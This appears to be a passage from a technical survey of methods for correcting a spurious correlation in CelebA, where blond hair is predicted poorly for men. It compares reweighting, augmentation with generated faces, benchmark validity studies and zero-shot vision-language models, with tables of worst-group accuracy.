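| Balancing classes by sampling | No | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Balancing classes by discarding | No | 69.6% | 45.2% |
| Reweighting groups | Yes | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Subsampling groups | Yes | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% | 65.6% |

The choice of settings lowered worst-group accuracy by 15.6 points for standard training and 19.7 points for JTT. Standard training with group labels only for validation scored 73.5%, higher than any method that had group labels only for training. If researchers can label only one of the two sets, these results suggest labelling the validation set, which is also much smaller.

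### Choosing settings on 182 blond men

CelebA's validation set has 182 blond men. At 85% accuracy on them, the standard error is 2.6 points even if all the images are independent.

Liu and colleagues tested how small this set can be by tuning JTT on a fifth, a tenth and a twentieth of the validation images. Worst-group accuracy on the full test set was 81.1%, 81.1% and 82.2%, no lower than when they tuned on all the validation images. The smallest set had 993 images, which would include only about nine blond men.

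Nine images were probably enough because poor settings give much lower accuracy. If one classifier recognises 81% of blond men and another 41%, the worse one would score higher on nine independent images only about 2% of the time. Choosing between two good classifiers is much harder. If their true accuracies differ by two points and they disagree on 20 of the 182 images, the worse one will get the higher validation score about one time in seven.

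A small validation set can therefore show that a method needs a strong penalty or a short training run, but it can't reliably identify the best of 50 combinations. The chosen combination's validation score will also tend to be too high, since it was chosen partly by luck. Its test score doesn't have this bias, because the test set contains different people. But the bias can return if researchers develop several methods and publish the one that does best on the 180 test images.

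### Eight blond men for training and two for validation

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (April 2026) tested correction methods where minority images are much scarcer. One version of its blond-hair task has 250 non-blond women, 250 non-blond men, 490 blond women and ten blond men across the training and validation sets. Eight of the blond men are in the training set and two are in the validation set. The test set has 20,260 images, including 165 in the smallest group.

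The study trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on these 800 training images, and then applied five methods to the same network. DFR and group DRO were two of them. The others use explanations of the network's behaviour:

- P-ClArC looks for a direction in the network's features that distinguishes men from women, and removes that component from every image's features.
- RR-ClArC finds the same kind of direction, then retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it.
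- CFKD edits images until the network changes its answer. A teacher checks whether the hair colour really changed, and if it did not, the edited image joins the training set with its original label.

| Method | Worst group | Mean of group accuracies |
|---|---:|---:|
| Uncorrected network | 40.6% | 76.2% |
| DFR | 41.8% | 76.9% |
| Group DRO | 43.0% | 77.2% |
| P-ClArC | 55.8% | 77.1% |
| RR-ClArC | 66.1% | 78.6% |
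| CFKD | 67.9% | 87.2% |

DFR recognised only two more of the 165 blond men than the uncorrected network did, and group DRO only four more. DFR gained so little because its balanced set had eight images per group, all from the original training set, and the network already classified all 32 correctly. The loss was close to zero, so there was almost nothing left to learn. The purpose of this design was to give every method the same data, although DFR works better with held-out images.

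CFKD had the highest mean of group accuracies in six of the study's nine test cases, which also included medical images and synthetic squares. It had an advantage because its teacher, standing in for a human expert, was a network trained on balanced data. Sidney Bender, one of the study's two authors, also helped develop CFKD. On blond men, its lead over RR-ClArC was only 1.8 points, or about three images.

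With two blond men in the validation set, measured accuracy on them can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A network that recognises half of all blond men has a 25% chance of scoring 100%. According to the study, model selection under these conditions is unreliable, and some methods did better with guessed group labels than with the true ones.

The study made those guesses with SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps of the network's decisions. On the blond-hair task, SpRAy never found usable groups and often sorted the photographs by background colour instead of gender. Ten examples may therefore be too few to discover an unknown minority group this way, although clustering might work better on all of CelebA.

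### Whether a CelebA ranking holds elsewhere

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published results for 22 methods across several datasets. Worst-group accuracies on CelebA and Waterbirds were only mildly correlated. The correlation was negative between Waterbirds and NICO++, a dataset of objects, plants and animals in settings such as grass or water. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

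Sampling error is too small to explain the weak agreement between CelebA and Waterbirds. The methods' scores on CelebA have a standard deviation of 13.9 points, and testing on 180 images gives a standard error of about 2.6 points, so sampling error would account for only about 3% of the variance between methods. It matters more at the top of the ranking, where scores are close together. In a separate table of the paper's results, the best method on Waterbirds is LISA, not DFR.

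Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark. Standard training must do clearly worse on some groups than on others. Different methods must get different scores. The benchmark must agree more closely with benchmarks that pose a similar problem than with those that don't.

To measure similarity for the third requirement, they train one standard and one reweighted model on each dataset and compare how well the two predict the labels of the worst group:

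$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{worst-group labels} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{worst-group labels} \mid \text{standard model})}$$

A high $K$ means the spurious correlation is a large part of what makes the task difficult. The table shows results for five of the benchmarks. The second and third columns are standard deviations in percentage points, and a higher value in the fourth column means better agreement.

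| Benchmark | Accuracy across groups, standard training | WGA across methods | Agreement with similar benchmarks | $K$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CelebA | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 | 2.39 |
| Waterbirds | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 | 1.32 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 | 1.35 |
| MultiNLI | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 | −0.15 |
| ImageNetBG (objects and backgrounds) | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 | −0.01 |

CelebA meets all three requirements, while ImageNetBG meets none and MultiNLI fails the third. CelebA also has the highest $K$ of the 11 benchmarks in the paper, and NICO++ has the lowest, at −0.47. Good results on CelebA show that a method can counter a very strong spurious correlation, but they are weak evidence about how it will do on tasks like NICO++, where the difficulty has other causes.

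Bell and colleagues therefore suggest calculating $K$ for a new dataset and using the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest value. They tested this by treating each benchmark in turn as the new dataset. For CelebA, the closest benchmark was CheXpert, where a weighted loss called CBLoss did best. CBLoss scored 87.4% on CelebA, while Group DRO, which had the best average over all benchmarks, scored 87.2%. The difference is less than one image of a blond man. The rule gave the best or joint-best result on five of eight datasets, but on MetaShift, which shows cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, the method it selected scored almost eight points lower than an alternative. The rule is a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't replace testing several methods on the new data.

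Despite CelebA's good results, Bell and colleagues object to it on ethical grounds, stating their "firm view that CelebA should not be used for benchmarking". They argue that using an outside annotator's binary gender label reinforces views of gender that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people.

One could reply that the trained classifiers predict only hair colour, and that researchers need some record of gender to discover that a classifier fails on men. This justifies using the labels to check a face classifier better than it justifies using CelebA to compare training methods in general. For comparing methods, Bell and colleagues made Citybirds, a version of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, which meets all three requirements and needs no labels for people. But its $K$ is 1.32, so it doesn't test methods against a correlation as strong as CelebA's.

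## Adding edited or generated images of the rare group

Reweighting can only reuse the 1,387 photographs of blond men in CelebA's training set, and a large network soon memorises them. Augmentation adds edited or generated images. If these show blond men with other faces, beards and haircuts, the network can no longer fit the training data just by recognising the original men, and it is more likely to learn what blond hair looks like on a man.

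The images add different amounts of new variation depending on how researchers make them. The simplest methods alter one photograph, others combine two, and the most recent generate faces of people who don't exist.

### Crops, flips and colour shifts

Many training programs randomly crop, flip or rotate photographs, which needs no group labels and almost no extra time. In *Assessing Dataset Bias in Computer Vision*, Deviyani (2022) compared ways of balancing a sample of UTKFace, another face dataset. Making extra images by geometric changes took several minutes, while StarGAN, a network that generates altered faces, took 40 to 50 hours. Classifiers trained with the geometrically changed images did almost as well as those trained with StarGAN's.

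In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers for 13 CelebA labels, including Blond_Hair, and recorded each one's accuracy on men or on women, whichever was lower. The mean of these accuracies rose from 89.2% without augmentation to 89.8% with random flips and 90.2% with RandAugment, which applies several random changes to each photograph. These figures cover all men or all women, so they don't show what happened to blond men. Flipping photographs of blond men also adds no new men to the training data.

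Colour shifts are risky for this task because a change in hue or saturation can turn blond hair brown or grey while the label stays "blond". A tight crop can also make the label wrong by cutting off the hair. Goel, Gu and colleagues (2020) warn in *Model Patching* that colour shifts can distort the class. On Waterbirds, they penalised a network for giving different predictions on altered versions of the same image. Worst-group accuracy was 88.5% with a moderate penalty and 79.2% with one four times as strong. The alterations also included rotations and flips, so the drop can't be attributed to colour alone. Hair colour also depends on colour more directly than bird type does.

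### Mixing two photographs

LISA, the method in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (2022), blends two training images pixel by pixel and blends their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

The program draws the proportion $\lambda$ at random. It also chooses at random between two kinds of pair:

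- **Same hair label, different gender.** A blond man and a blond woman give a blurred face of mixed gender with the label "blond". Gender varies while the label stays fixed.
- **Same gender, different hair label.** A blend of 70% blond man and 30% non-blond man has the label "70% blond". The label changes with the hair while gender stays fixed.

The training set contains about 32 million pairs of a blond man and a blond woman, but the pairs all reuse the same 1,387 men.

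LISA also trains the network on blond men far more often than standard training does. The program draws the first image of each pair from the whole training set and then picks a partner. Under the first rule, every blond woman is paired with a blond man, so about 15% of the blends include a blond man. Under the second rule, every non-blond man is paired with a blond man, which raises the share to about 42%. In standard training, blond men make up 0.85% of the images. An improvement over standard training could therefore come from this oversampling as much as from the blending, so the fair comparison is with reweighting.

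### Turning blond women into men

Goel and colleagues instead edited whole faces with CycleGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN) that learns to translate images from one group to another, for example from blond women to blond men. In a GAN, one network makes images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. Translating all the blond women in the training set would give 22,880 new images of blond men, each with the pose, lighting and hair of a different photograph.

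The classifier then trains on the original and edited images, with a penalty if its answers differ between the male and female versions of a face. Let $f(\tilde{x}_z)$ be its prediction for version $z$, $\bar{f}$ the average prediction over the $k$ versions, and KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The main part of the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{z} \text{KL}\left(f(\tilde{x}_z)\,\|\,\bar{f}\right)$$

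If the network gives "blond" a probability of 0.9 for the female version and 0.3 for the male version, this is about 0.21. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, it is only 0.01.

Goel and colleagues removed many non-blond women from CelebA, so that most non-blond faces were men's, and tested the method on this modified dataset. The table gives each group's accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Group | Standard training | Group DRO | Edited images and penalty |
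|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Non-blond women | 81.1% | 89.3% | 92.2% |
| Non-blond men | 98.1% | 92.2% | 93.7% |
| Blond women | 98.1% | 94.1% | 91.1% |
| Blond men | 60.0% | 82.2% | 83.5% |

The method also includes a variant of group DRO, so the comparison with group DRO isolates the effect of the editing. On blond men the difference is 1.3 points, or two to three photographs if the evaluation used the official test set. The gain on non-blond women is easier to trust because that group has thousands of test images. The small difference on blond men is consistent with Jung and colleagues' experiment, in which adding edited faces to standard training without any group weighting barely narrowed the gap between men and women.

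### Closing the gap by doing worse

An augmentation method can look good or bad depending on the score used, as Zietlow and colleagues found when they re-examined a range of fairness methods. In face classifiers, many of the methods made both groups worse off. This is more extreme than "levelling down", a term their paper's title takes from a debate in law and philosophy, which means achieving equality by making the better-off worse off.

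Their explanation divides a group's error into three parts: noise in the labels ($N$), the model's inability to fit the data ($B$, for bias) and the extra error on new images ($V$, for variance). Leaving out the constants that multiply $N$ and $V$, the gap between groups 1 and 2 is

$$E_{\text{fair}} = \left|(N_1 + B_1 + V_1) - (N_2 + B_2 + V_2)\right| \approx |V_1 - V_2|$$

A large network fits its training images almost perfectly in both groups, so $B$ is close to zero. A rule requiring equal accuracy on the training set therefore has nothing to correct. Making the network less accurate overall can still shrink the gap, but only better performance on new images can help the worse-off group.

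Zietlow and colleagues also set $N$ to zero because CelebA records only one label per image. This is questionable. Duplicate photographs with contradictory labels show that some labels are wrong, and a wrong label in the test set can still make a correct prediction count as an error.

They compared each method with a similar network that had no fairness correction. The table shows the changes in percentage points, calculated from their means over the 13 labels. The two groups are men and women.

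| Method | Accuracy, better group | Accuracy, worse group | Lowest true-positive rate | Equal-opportunity gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Weighting images | −0.31 | −0.46 | +2.65 | −7.53 |
| Predicting label and gender together | +0.03 | −0.13 | −2.03 | −0.12 |
| Separate outputs for men and women | −0.62 | −0.59 | +8.96 | −5.64 |
| Removing gender from the features | −0.51 | −1.44 | −16.37 | +3.67 |
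| Adding a balanced set of GAN images | −0.43 | −0.29 | −0.09 | −3.43 |
| Penalty on the gap | −0.04 | −2.28 | −9.00 | −8.77 |
| FairMixup | −3.43 | −5.08 | −28.65 | −4.39 |
| g-SMOTE | +0.13 | +0.21 | −3.02 | +2.57 |
| Adaptive g-SMOTE | −0.02 | +0.22 | −1.56 | +1.74 |

All seven existing methods lowered accuracy for the worse-off group, and six lowered it for both groups. The clearest case is the penalty on the gap, which cut the difference in true-positive rates from 12.5 points to 3.8, mostly by making the network miss more people of both genders. Zietlow and colleagues therefore recommend judging a method by its accuracy on the worst group.

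The true-positive rate is the more relevant column for blond men, because the rate for men is the accuracy on blond men. Weighting images and using separate outputs did not level down by this measure, since both raised the lower of the rates for men and women. Both versions of g-SMOTE, Zietlow and colleagues' own method, lowered it.

Overall accuracy on men and on women is a poor measure of accuracy on blond men. For Blond_Hair, adaptive g-SMOTE raised the lower of the accuracies for men and women from 91.96% to 92.10% with 10,000 training images. The lower accuracy was almost certainly the one for women. The error rates of Hooker and colleagues' standard networks correspond to about 93% accuracy on women and 98% on men, even though the networks miss most blond men.

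### Interpolating between faces

The name g-SMOTE refers to SMOTE, an older method that creates a new data point on the line between two existing ones. Averaging the pixels of two faces gives a blurred double image, so Zietlow and colleagues interpolate inside a GAN:

1. Turn every training photograph into a list of numbers, its latent code, from which the GAN can redraw the face.
2. Pick a photograph and find the nearest codes among images with the same target label.
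3. Choose a few of these neighbours at random. Three worked best.
4. Take a random weighted average of the codes, $z_{\text{new}} = \sum_j w_j z_j$, where the weights are never negative and add up to 1.
5. Let the GAN draw the face for $z_{\text{new}}$, and give it the shared label.

After each training step, the adaptive version identifies the group on which the model performs worst, using held-out images. It then generates new images for that group and adds them to an extended training set. Each later batch comes from either the original or the extended set.

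In a test closer to the blond-hair task, Zietlow and colleagues formed four groups from gender and the target label, and averaged results over 32 CelebA labels. With about 160,000 training images, worst-group accuracy was 61.7% for standard training, 61.8% for ordinary g-SMOTE and 68.1% for the adaptive version. Average accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8% with the adaptive version. With 10,000 training images, the corresponding worst-group accuracies were 62.2%, 63.5% and 64.4%.

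On the full training set, new faces helped only when the program targeted the worst group. The researchers didn't test whether showing real photographs of that group more often would have worked as well, so the 6.3-point gain may come more from the targeting than from the GAN. The method also requires neighbours to share only the target label, not necessarily the gender. Blond women outnumber blond men 16 to one, so some of a blond man's neighbours could be women, and the new face might then not look like a man's.

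### The traces that generators leave

Generators leave small regularities in their images, so a network may learn to recognise which images are generated. Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, argue that this creates a new shortcut when a training set mixes real and generated images.

A researcher would need to generate 70,242 images of blond men, 48,749 of blond women and 4,755 of non-blond men to bring every group in CelebA up to 71,629 images, the size of the largest group, non-blond women.

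| Images | Women who are blond | Men who are blond |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real | 24.2% | 2.0% |
| Generated | 100% | 93.7% |
| All | 50% | 50% |

Gender alone no longer predicts hair colour in the combined set, but gender and whether the image is real or generated together predict it very well. A network that can detect generated images could classify nearly all of them as blond and still classify real men as non-blond. All test photographs are real, so the network would fail on blond men as before.

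Adding an equal number of generated images to every group doesn't solve this. Qraitem and colleagues prove that no set of added images can make the label independent of gender and origin (real or generated) together, because label and gender remain correlated among the real images. The theorem doesn't show how strongly a network will use this correlation, and it doesn't apply if the researcher also discards real images.

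Their solution is to train the network first on a balanced set of generated images and then on the real ones. They tested this with smiling as the target on CelebA-HQ, a higher-quality version of part of CelebA, and varied how strongly smiling correlated with gender. Averaged over five correlation strengths, worst-group accuracy was 58.9% without generated images, 69.6% with generated images that copied the imbalance of the real ones, and 82.3% with balanced ones. Pretraining on more faces therefore helped even when the faces were unbalanced, and balancing them added another 12.7 points.

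### Blond men from a diffusion model

Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, applied this two-stage approach to blond hair. They used Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until the picture matches a text prompt. Prompts alone gave pictures that didn't look much like CelebA's, so they also tuned the model on CelebA photographs in three ways:

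- **LoRA** trains a small number of extra weights on images from one group.
- **DreamBooth** ties a made-up word to 100 photographs from one group, so that a prompt containing the word gives similar pictures.
- **Clustered DreamBooth** first sorts each group into 20 clusters of similar photographs and tunes a separate model on each, which makes 80 models for CelebA.

For each method, they generated 5,000 images per group and kept the 3,750 that best matched the hair colour and the group's real photographs, according to CLIP. They trained a ResNet-50 on these 15,000 images, then froze its feature extractor and retrained the last layer on all the real training images, sampling blond and non-blond faces equally often.

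For ordinary CelebA, Basu and colleagues generated images of blond men with models tuned on real blond men. In a second test, they cut the training set until blond women and non-blond men made up 99.9% of it. This left at most about 90 images of blond men and non-blond women combined, so they generated blond men with the models tuned on blond women. They stressed "male" in the prompt and used a second prompt to steer the model away from "female". Leaving the made-up word out of the prompt gave more accurate pictures.

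| Method | Worst group, ordinary CelebA | Worst group, reduced CelebA |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard training | 47.8% | 31.7% |
| *From Fake to Real* | 68.9% | 22.8% |
| Stable Diffusion, prompts only | 76.4% | 77.1% |
| LoRA | 82.3% | 73.5% |
| DreamBooth | 82.1% | 78.8% |
| Clustered DreamBooth | 84.1% | 81.8% |
| Group DRO | 88.9% | 27.2% |

The published averages aren't comparable across methods. Standard training is listed with a group average of 94.9%, but its accuracy on one of the four groups is 47.8%, so the unweighted average can't be more than 87%.

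On ordinary CelebA, generating faces took a lot of work and scored lower than group DRO. Both methods need the Male labels, as does subsampling, which reached 85.6% in Idrissi and colleagues' study without any generated images. Basu and colleagues got their best CelebA result with generated images by combining them with subsampling. They pretrained on images from Clustered DreamBooth, then trained the whole network on a balanced subset of real photographs, and reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.8 ± 1.3%.

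Generated faces made a large difference on the reduced dataset. Group DRO had too few real photographs of the rare groups, while the diffusion model could draw on its own training data. Prompts alone gave 77.1%, so tuning on blond women added less than five points, or about eight more photographs classified correctly if blond men were the worst group. Much of the benefit came from what Stable Diffusion had already learned. A few hundred more real photographs of blond men might have worked as well, but nobody made that comparison.

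Mixing real and generated images in a single stage barely improved worst-group accuracy on ordinary CelebA. It was 48.3% when the researchers added a balanced generated set to all the real images, and 46.7% when they balanced the combined set. The second result is more informative because blond men were no longer rare in that set. Low accuracy there would be expected if the network had learned to tell generated faces from real ones. On UTKFace, however, mixing came within 1.2 points of the two-stage method, so mixing doesn't always perform this poorly.

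### Generating without group labels

To ask a generator for "a blond man", a researcher must already know that blond men are the problem. In that sense the prompt is a group label, even if nobody has labelled the training images. *SAGE* avoids this by finding the groups automatically:

1. Turn all training images into CLIP features and cluster them separately within each hair class.
2. Give each cluster its own made-up word and tune Stable Diffusion on prompts that combine the hair colour with that word.
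3. Merge clusters whose words have come to mean nearly the same thing.
4. Generate as many images as the training set contains, 162,770 for CelebA, and choose small clusters more often. The probability of choosing a merged cluster of $N_m$ real images is proportional to $1/N_m$.
5. Train a network in the standard way on the real and generated images together.
6. Generate a second, small set with the same number of images from every merged cluster, and retrain only the last layer on it.

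The method reached 85.7 ± 0.3% worst-group accuracy on CelebA and 90.1% on average. The best label-free alternative in the comparison, MaskTune, reached 78.0%. MaskTune hides the image regions that a network relies on most, which forces it to use other cues. The 7.7-point lead means about 14 more blond men classified correctly, but its size depends on which methods are compared. ExMap reached 84.4% without group labels, and the tree of easy and hard branches reached 86.1%.

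The ablations show which steps matter. The first three rows come from a single run each, and the last two are means of three runs.

| Training | Worst group |
|---|---:|
| Real images only | 44.6% |
| Real images and 162,770 generated from the hair label alone | 44.1% |
| Real images and 162,770 generated for small clusters | 49.8% |
| Real images only, last layer retrained on 564 generated images | 82.6% |
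| Full method | 85.7% |

The 564 images for the last layer raised the score by 38 points, while the 162,770 training images raised it by five. ASPIRE, another generative method in the comparison, similarly scored 50.5% with standard training and 85.5% with a retrained last layer. Most of the gain therefore comes from correcting how the last layer uses existing features, as with DFR, rather than from teaching the network new ones. In Idrissi and colleagues' study, drawing blond and non-blond images equally often gave 82.9% without any generated faces, so class balance could explain much of the effect.

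It is also unclear how well the clusters single out blond men. In a separate clustering of 182,637 training and validation images, an average of 98.2% of the images in a cluster show people of the same gender. Only 1,569 of those images, or 0.9%, show blond men, so the average could still be 98.2% even if all of them were in clusters of women.

In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) offer another way to find the prompt. They train a linear classifier on CLIP features to separate the images a network gets right from those it gets wrong. CLIP places captions in the same space as images, so they can pick the caption that best matches the errors and give it to a diffusion model.

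The researchers tested the detection step on CelebA faces labelled young or old, using a training set where most old people were men and most young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the images but 89% of those the method flagged as errors. The captions correctly pointed to gender. This only partly answers the objection, because the researchers wrote the list of possible captions, which included gender. They also used a validation set balanced by age and gender. A user still needs a rough idea of what might be wrong, though not a label for every image.

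### Fifty thousand faces and the average

Some researchers use "minority" for any unusual image. *Boost-and-Skip* (Kim and Ye, 2025) makes a diffusion model produce such images by starting from stronger noise than usual and skipping the first steps of noise removal. The resulting images differ from their nearest neighbours in the data, but the difference might be a rare pose or a strange hat as easily as a rare combination of hair colour and gender.

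For ResNet-18 networks trained to predict all 40 attributes, adding 50,000 of these faces to CelebA's training set raised mean accuracy from 89.8% to 90.2%. Adding 50,000 faces from an ordinary diffusion model instead gave 89.7%.

The gain of 0.4 percentage points in the mean does not show whether accuracy on blond men improved or worsened. The mean covers 40 answers for each of 19,962 test images, or 798,480 answers. If a network that misses 106 blond men recognised them all, the mean would rise by 0.013 points, which disappears when the published figures are rounded to a tenth of a point. The 0.4-point gain corresponds to about 3,200 more correct answers, which could concern any attribute and any group.

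The labels for the new faces are another problem, because Um and colleagues took them from an existing classifier. If it had the usual weakness on blond men, it would label many of the generated ones as non-blond, and the added images would reinforce the error.

### When the generator has the same bias

Diffusion models are trained on pictures that contain their own correlations. Basu and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion to show water birds on land and avoid water, but more than half of the images still contained water. On their reduced version of UTKFace, they generated images of girls with models tuned on images of boys. Some of the results showed boys, and many were in black and white although the prompt discouraged it. Worst-group accuracy was 60.5% with Clustered DreamBooth and 67.8% with prompts alone.

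Researchers can discard bad images, but the filter has to check the right property. On ordinary CelebA, Basu and colleagues' filter raised worst-group accuracy from 81.1% with randomly chosen images to 84.1%, a difference of about five photographs. On the reduced dataset, the filter checked only hair colour, so a "blond man" who looked like a woman could pass. The researchers inspected examples and found that they looked like the intended group.

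Generated images of blond men may look realistic but vary too little. If most of them show long hair and no beard, a classifier trained on them can still fail on blond men with short hair and beards. Le and colleagues' classifier was least accurate on bearded blond people, so such a set would leave out the faces that are most needed. Clustering the real photographs before tuning should help, because each cluster then supplies its own share of the images. Annotators could check the result by counting beards, short haircuts and darker shades of blond in a few hundred generated faces and comparing the counts with those for real blond men.

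## Vision-language models tested without training on CelebA

Stable Diffusion could supply faces of blond men because it had already learned from huge numbers of images paired with text. Vision-language models, which process both images and text, learn from similar data and can classify hair colour directly. Researchers call this zero-shot classification when the model has not been trained on the task. A zero-shot model doesn't use the unbalanced training set that caused the original problem, and it doesn't learn from CelebA where the annotators drew the line between blond and not blond.

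### Matching descriptions and answering questions

OpenAI introduced CLIP, the best-known model that matches images to text, in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has two networks: one turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a text. OpenAI trained them on 400 million image-text pairs from the web to produce similar lists for an image and a text that belong together.

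To classify a face, a researcher writes a description for each hair class, such as "a photo of a celebrity with blonde hair" and "a photo of a celebrity with dark hair". If $v$ is the list for the photograph and $u_c$ the list for the description of class $c$, the prediction is the class with the highest cosine similarity:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{c} \frac{v \cdot u_c}{\|v\|\,\|u_c\|}$$

A photograph with a similarity of 0.24 to the first description and 0.22 to the second counts as blond. The wording of the descriptions therefore sets the cut-off, and some faces would change class if the second description mentioned brown hair instead of dark hair.

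Other vision-language models generate text. Qwen2-VL cuts a photograph into small squares, converts them into input that a language model can process alongside a question, and produces an answer word by word. For the blond-hair task, the question can be whether the person has blond hair, and the cut-off is the point at which "Yes" becomes more probable than "No".

The shortage of blond men in CelebA's training set doesn't affect a model that never trains on it. The model's accuracy on blond men depends on how often its own training data showed them and whether the accompanying text mentioned their hair, which none of the studies below measured. Web data has its own correlations, and the prompts may introduce another, since "blonde" is traditionally the feminine spelling in English. Here, "rare group" describes only the test set, which has 180 images of blond men, few enough to leave a wide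 margin of error.

### A comparison of 194 models

In July 2026, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* reported zero-shot results for 194 public CLIP-type models with 63 million to 3.6 billion weights. The researchers filled the template "a photo of a person with … hair" with four descriptions for the blond class (blonde, light blonde, golden and platinum blonde) and six for the other class (dark, black, brown, red, grey and auburn). Two more prompts covered brunette and bald people.

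They then ranked the models by different properties and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA had a correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on ImageNet, a general test with 1,000 kinds of object. The correlation was 0.57 with the size of the training data and 0.48 with the number of weights.

Larger models often have better training data, so the researchers also compared models that differed only in size. In 26 such comparisons, the larger model scored an average of 2.63 points higher on ImageNet but 0.56 points lower on CelebA worst-group accuracy. It did worse on CelebA in 16 comparisons and better in 10. For four models trained on the same two billion pairs, worst-group accuracy was 83.3%, 84.4%, 78.9% and 87.6%, from smallest to largest.

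This is good evidence that size alone doesn't reliably help, but weak evidence that it hurts. A split of 16 to 10 could easily occur by chance, and many of the comparisons share a model. If blond men are the worst group, a difference of 0.56 points in worst-group accuracy amounts to one photograph.

The training data made a clearer difference. The table gives the mean worst-group accuracy on CelebA for models trained on some of the datasets, and the standard deviation across models.

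| Training data | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---:|
| DFN-5B, filtered | 86.2 ± 0.6% |
| WebLI-10B | 84.7 ± 5.4% |
| CommonPool-12.8B, unfiltered | 82.1 ± 2.2% |
| DataComp-1B, filtered | 81.1 ± 6.0% |
| DFN-2B, filtered | 73.3 ± 7.8% |
| OpenAI-400M | 70.6 ± 18.2% |
| CommonPool-1B, unfiltered | 52.7 ± 8.8% |

A separate network selected the high-quality image-text pairs in DFN-5B. But filtering doesn't guarantee a high score, as DFN-2B shows. The networks also differ between rows, so the 28-point gap between the two sets of about a billion pairs each can't all be due to filtering.

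The best single model, a SigLIP network trained on WebLI, reached 89.2% without any training on CelebA, about the same as group DRO's 88.9%. Luck probably raised the SigLIP score somewhat, since it is the highest of 194 on the same test.

The paper doesn't report average or per-group accuracy on CelebA, so it is unclear for which models blond men are the worst group. A model can have low worst-group accuracy because it distinguishes hair colours poorly, or because its prompts set an unsuitable cut-off between classes. Repeating the test with 80 other templates left the correlations with model size and data size almost unchanged, at 0.49 and 0.52. These correlations therefore don't depend on one template, though an individual model's score still might.

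### Qwen2-VL and the change of worst group

Hosseini and colleagues published accuracies for each group when they tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL in 2025. They asked the model, "Does the person in the image have blond hair?", and told it to answer yes or no.

| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Non-blond women | 74.84% |
| Non-blond men | 81.70% |
| Blond women | 98.28% |
| Blond men | 96.63% |

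The worst group is now non-blond women, the largest group in CelebA. Blond men have the second-highest accuracy.

Hosseini and colleagues don't state which images they used, but they probably tested on the whole dataset. Their 96.63% accuracy for blond men matches 1,690 correct answers out of 1,749, the number of blond men in all three splits together. It doesn't fit the 180 blond men in the test split, where 173 correct answers give 96.11% and 174 give 96.67%, and it doesn't fit the validation or training counts either. A sample of some other size could also give 96.63%. Using every image is legitimate here because the researchers didn't train the model on CelebA, and it makes the result for blond men much more precise than one from 180 images.

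If the model had the same group accuracies on the official test set, its average accuracy would be

$$\frac{9{,}767(0.7484) + 7{,}535(0.8170) + 2{,}480(0.9828) + 180(0.9663)}{19{,}962} \approx 80.5\%$$

Always answering "not blond" would be correct for 86.7% of the test images, about 1,200 more than Qwen2-VL gets right. But that strategy has a worst-group accuracy of zero and a mean group accuracy of 50%, compared with 87.9% for Qwen2-VL. The model clearly detects blond hair, but it answers "Yes" for about 32% of the test images when only 13% have the blond label.

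### Mistakes or a broader definition of blond

These accuracies imply about 38,300 disagreements with the labels across the whole dataset. In roughly 37,800 of them, the model classified someone as blond whom the annotators had not. Difficulty recognizing hair color would produce more errors in the other direction. The imbalance suggests that Qwen2-VL uses a broader definition of blond than the annotators did, perhaps one that includes light brown hair.

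The model's answers differ from the labels on nearly one image in five, about twice as often as two human annotators disagreed with each other. Some of the difference could come from a general tendency to answer "Yes". Hosseini and colleagues found that models of this kind sometimes reported an object in a completely black image. Asking the model whether the hair is a colour other than blond would show how much this tendency matters.

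The ambiguous faces that Hosseini and colleagues published don't settle the question, because they all come from the other 545 or so disagreements, in which the label was blond and the model answered "No". Sorting the 37,800 faces by CelebA's other hair labels would be a better check. If most of them have brown hair or no hair-colour label, the model probably uses a different threshold for blond, but if many have black hair, it is making mistakes.

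The published accuracies allow a rough estimate of the effect of a stricter cut-off. If we again assume that the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the centres of the blond and non-blond curves are 2.7 standard deviations apart for men and 2.8 for women. For the standard networks of Hooker and colleagues, the same calculation gives 2.0 for men and 2.6 for women. Qwen2-VL therefore seems to separate blond from other hair almost equally well in both sexes, unlike the standard networks.

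The first row of the table uses the published accuracies, and the other two rows are estimates. At the strictest cut-off, non-blond women have the same error rate as in Hooker and colleagues' standard networks.

| Cut-off | Non-blond women | Non-blond men | Blond women | Blond men | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| As tested | 75% | 82% | 98% | 97% | 81% |
| Stricter | 89% | 93% | 94% | 89% | 91% |
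| Strictest | 96% | 98% | 85% | 78% | 95% |

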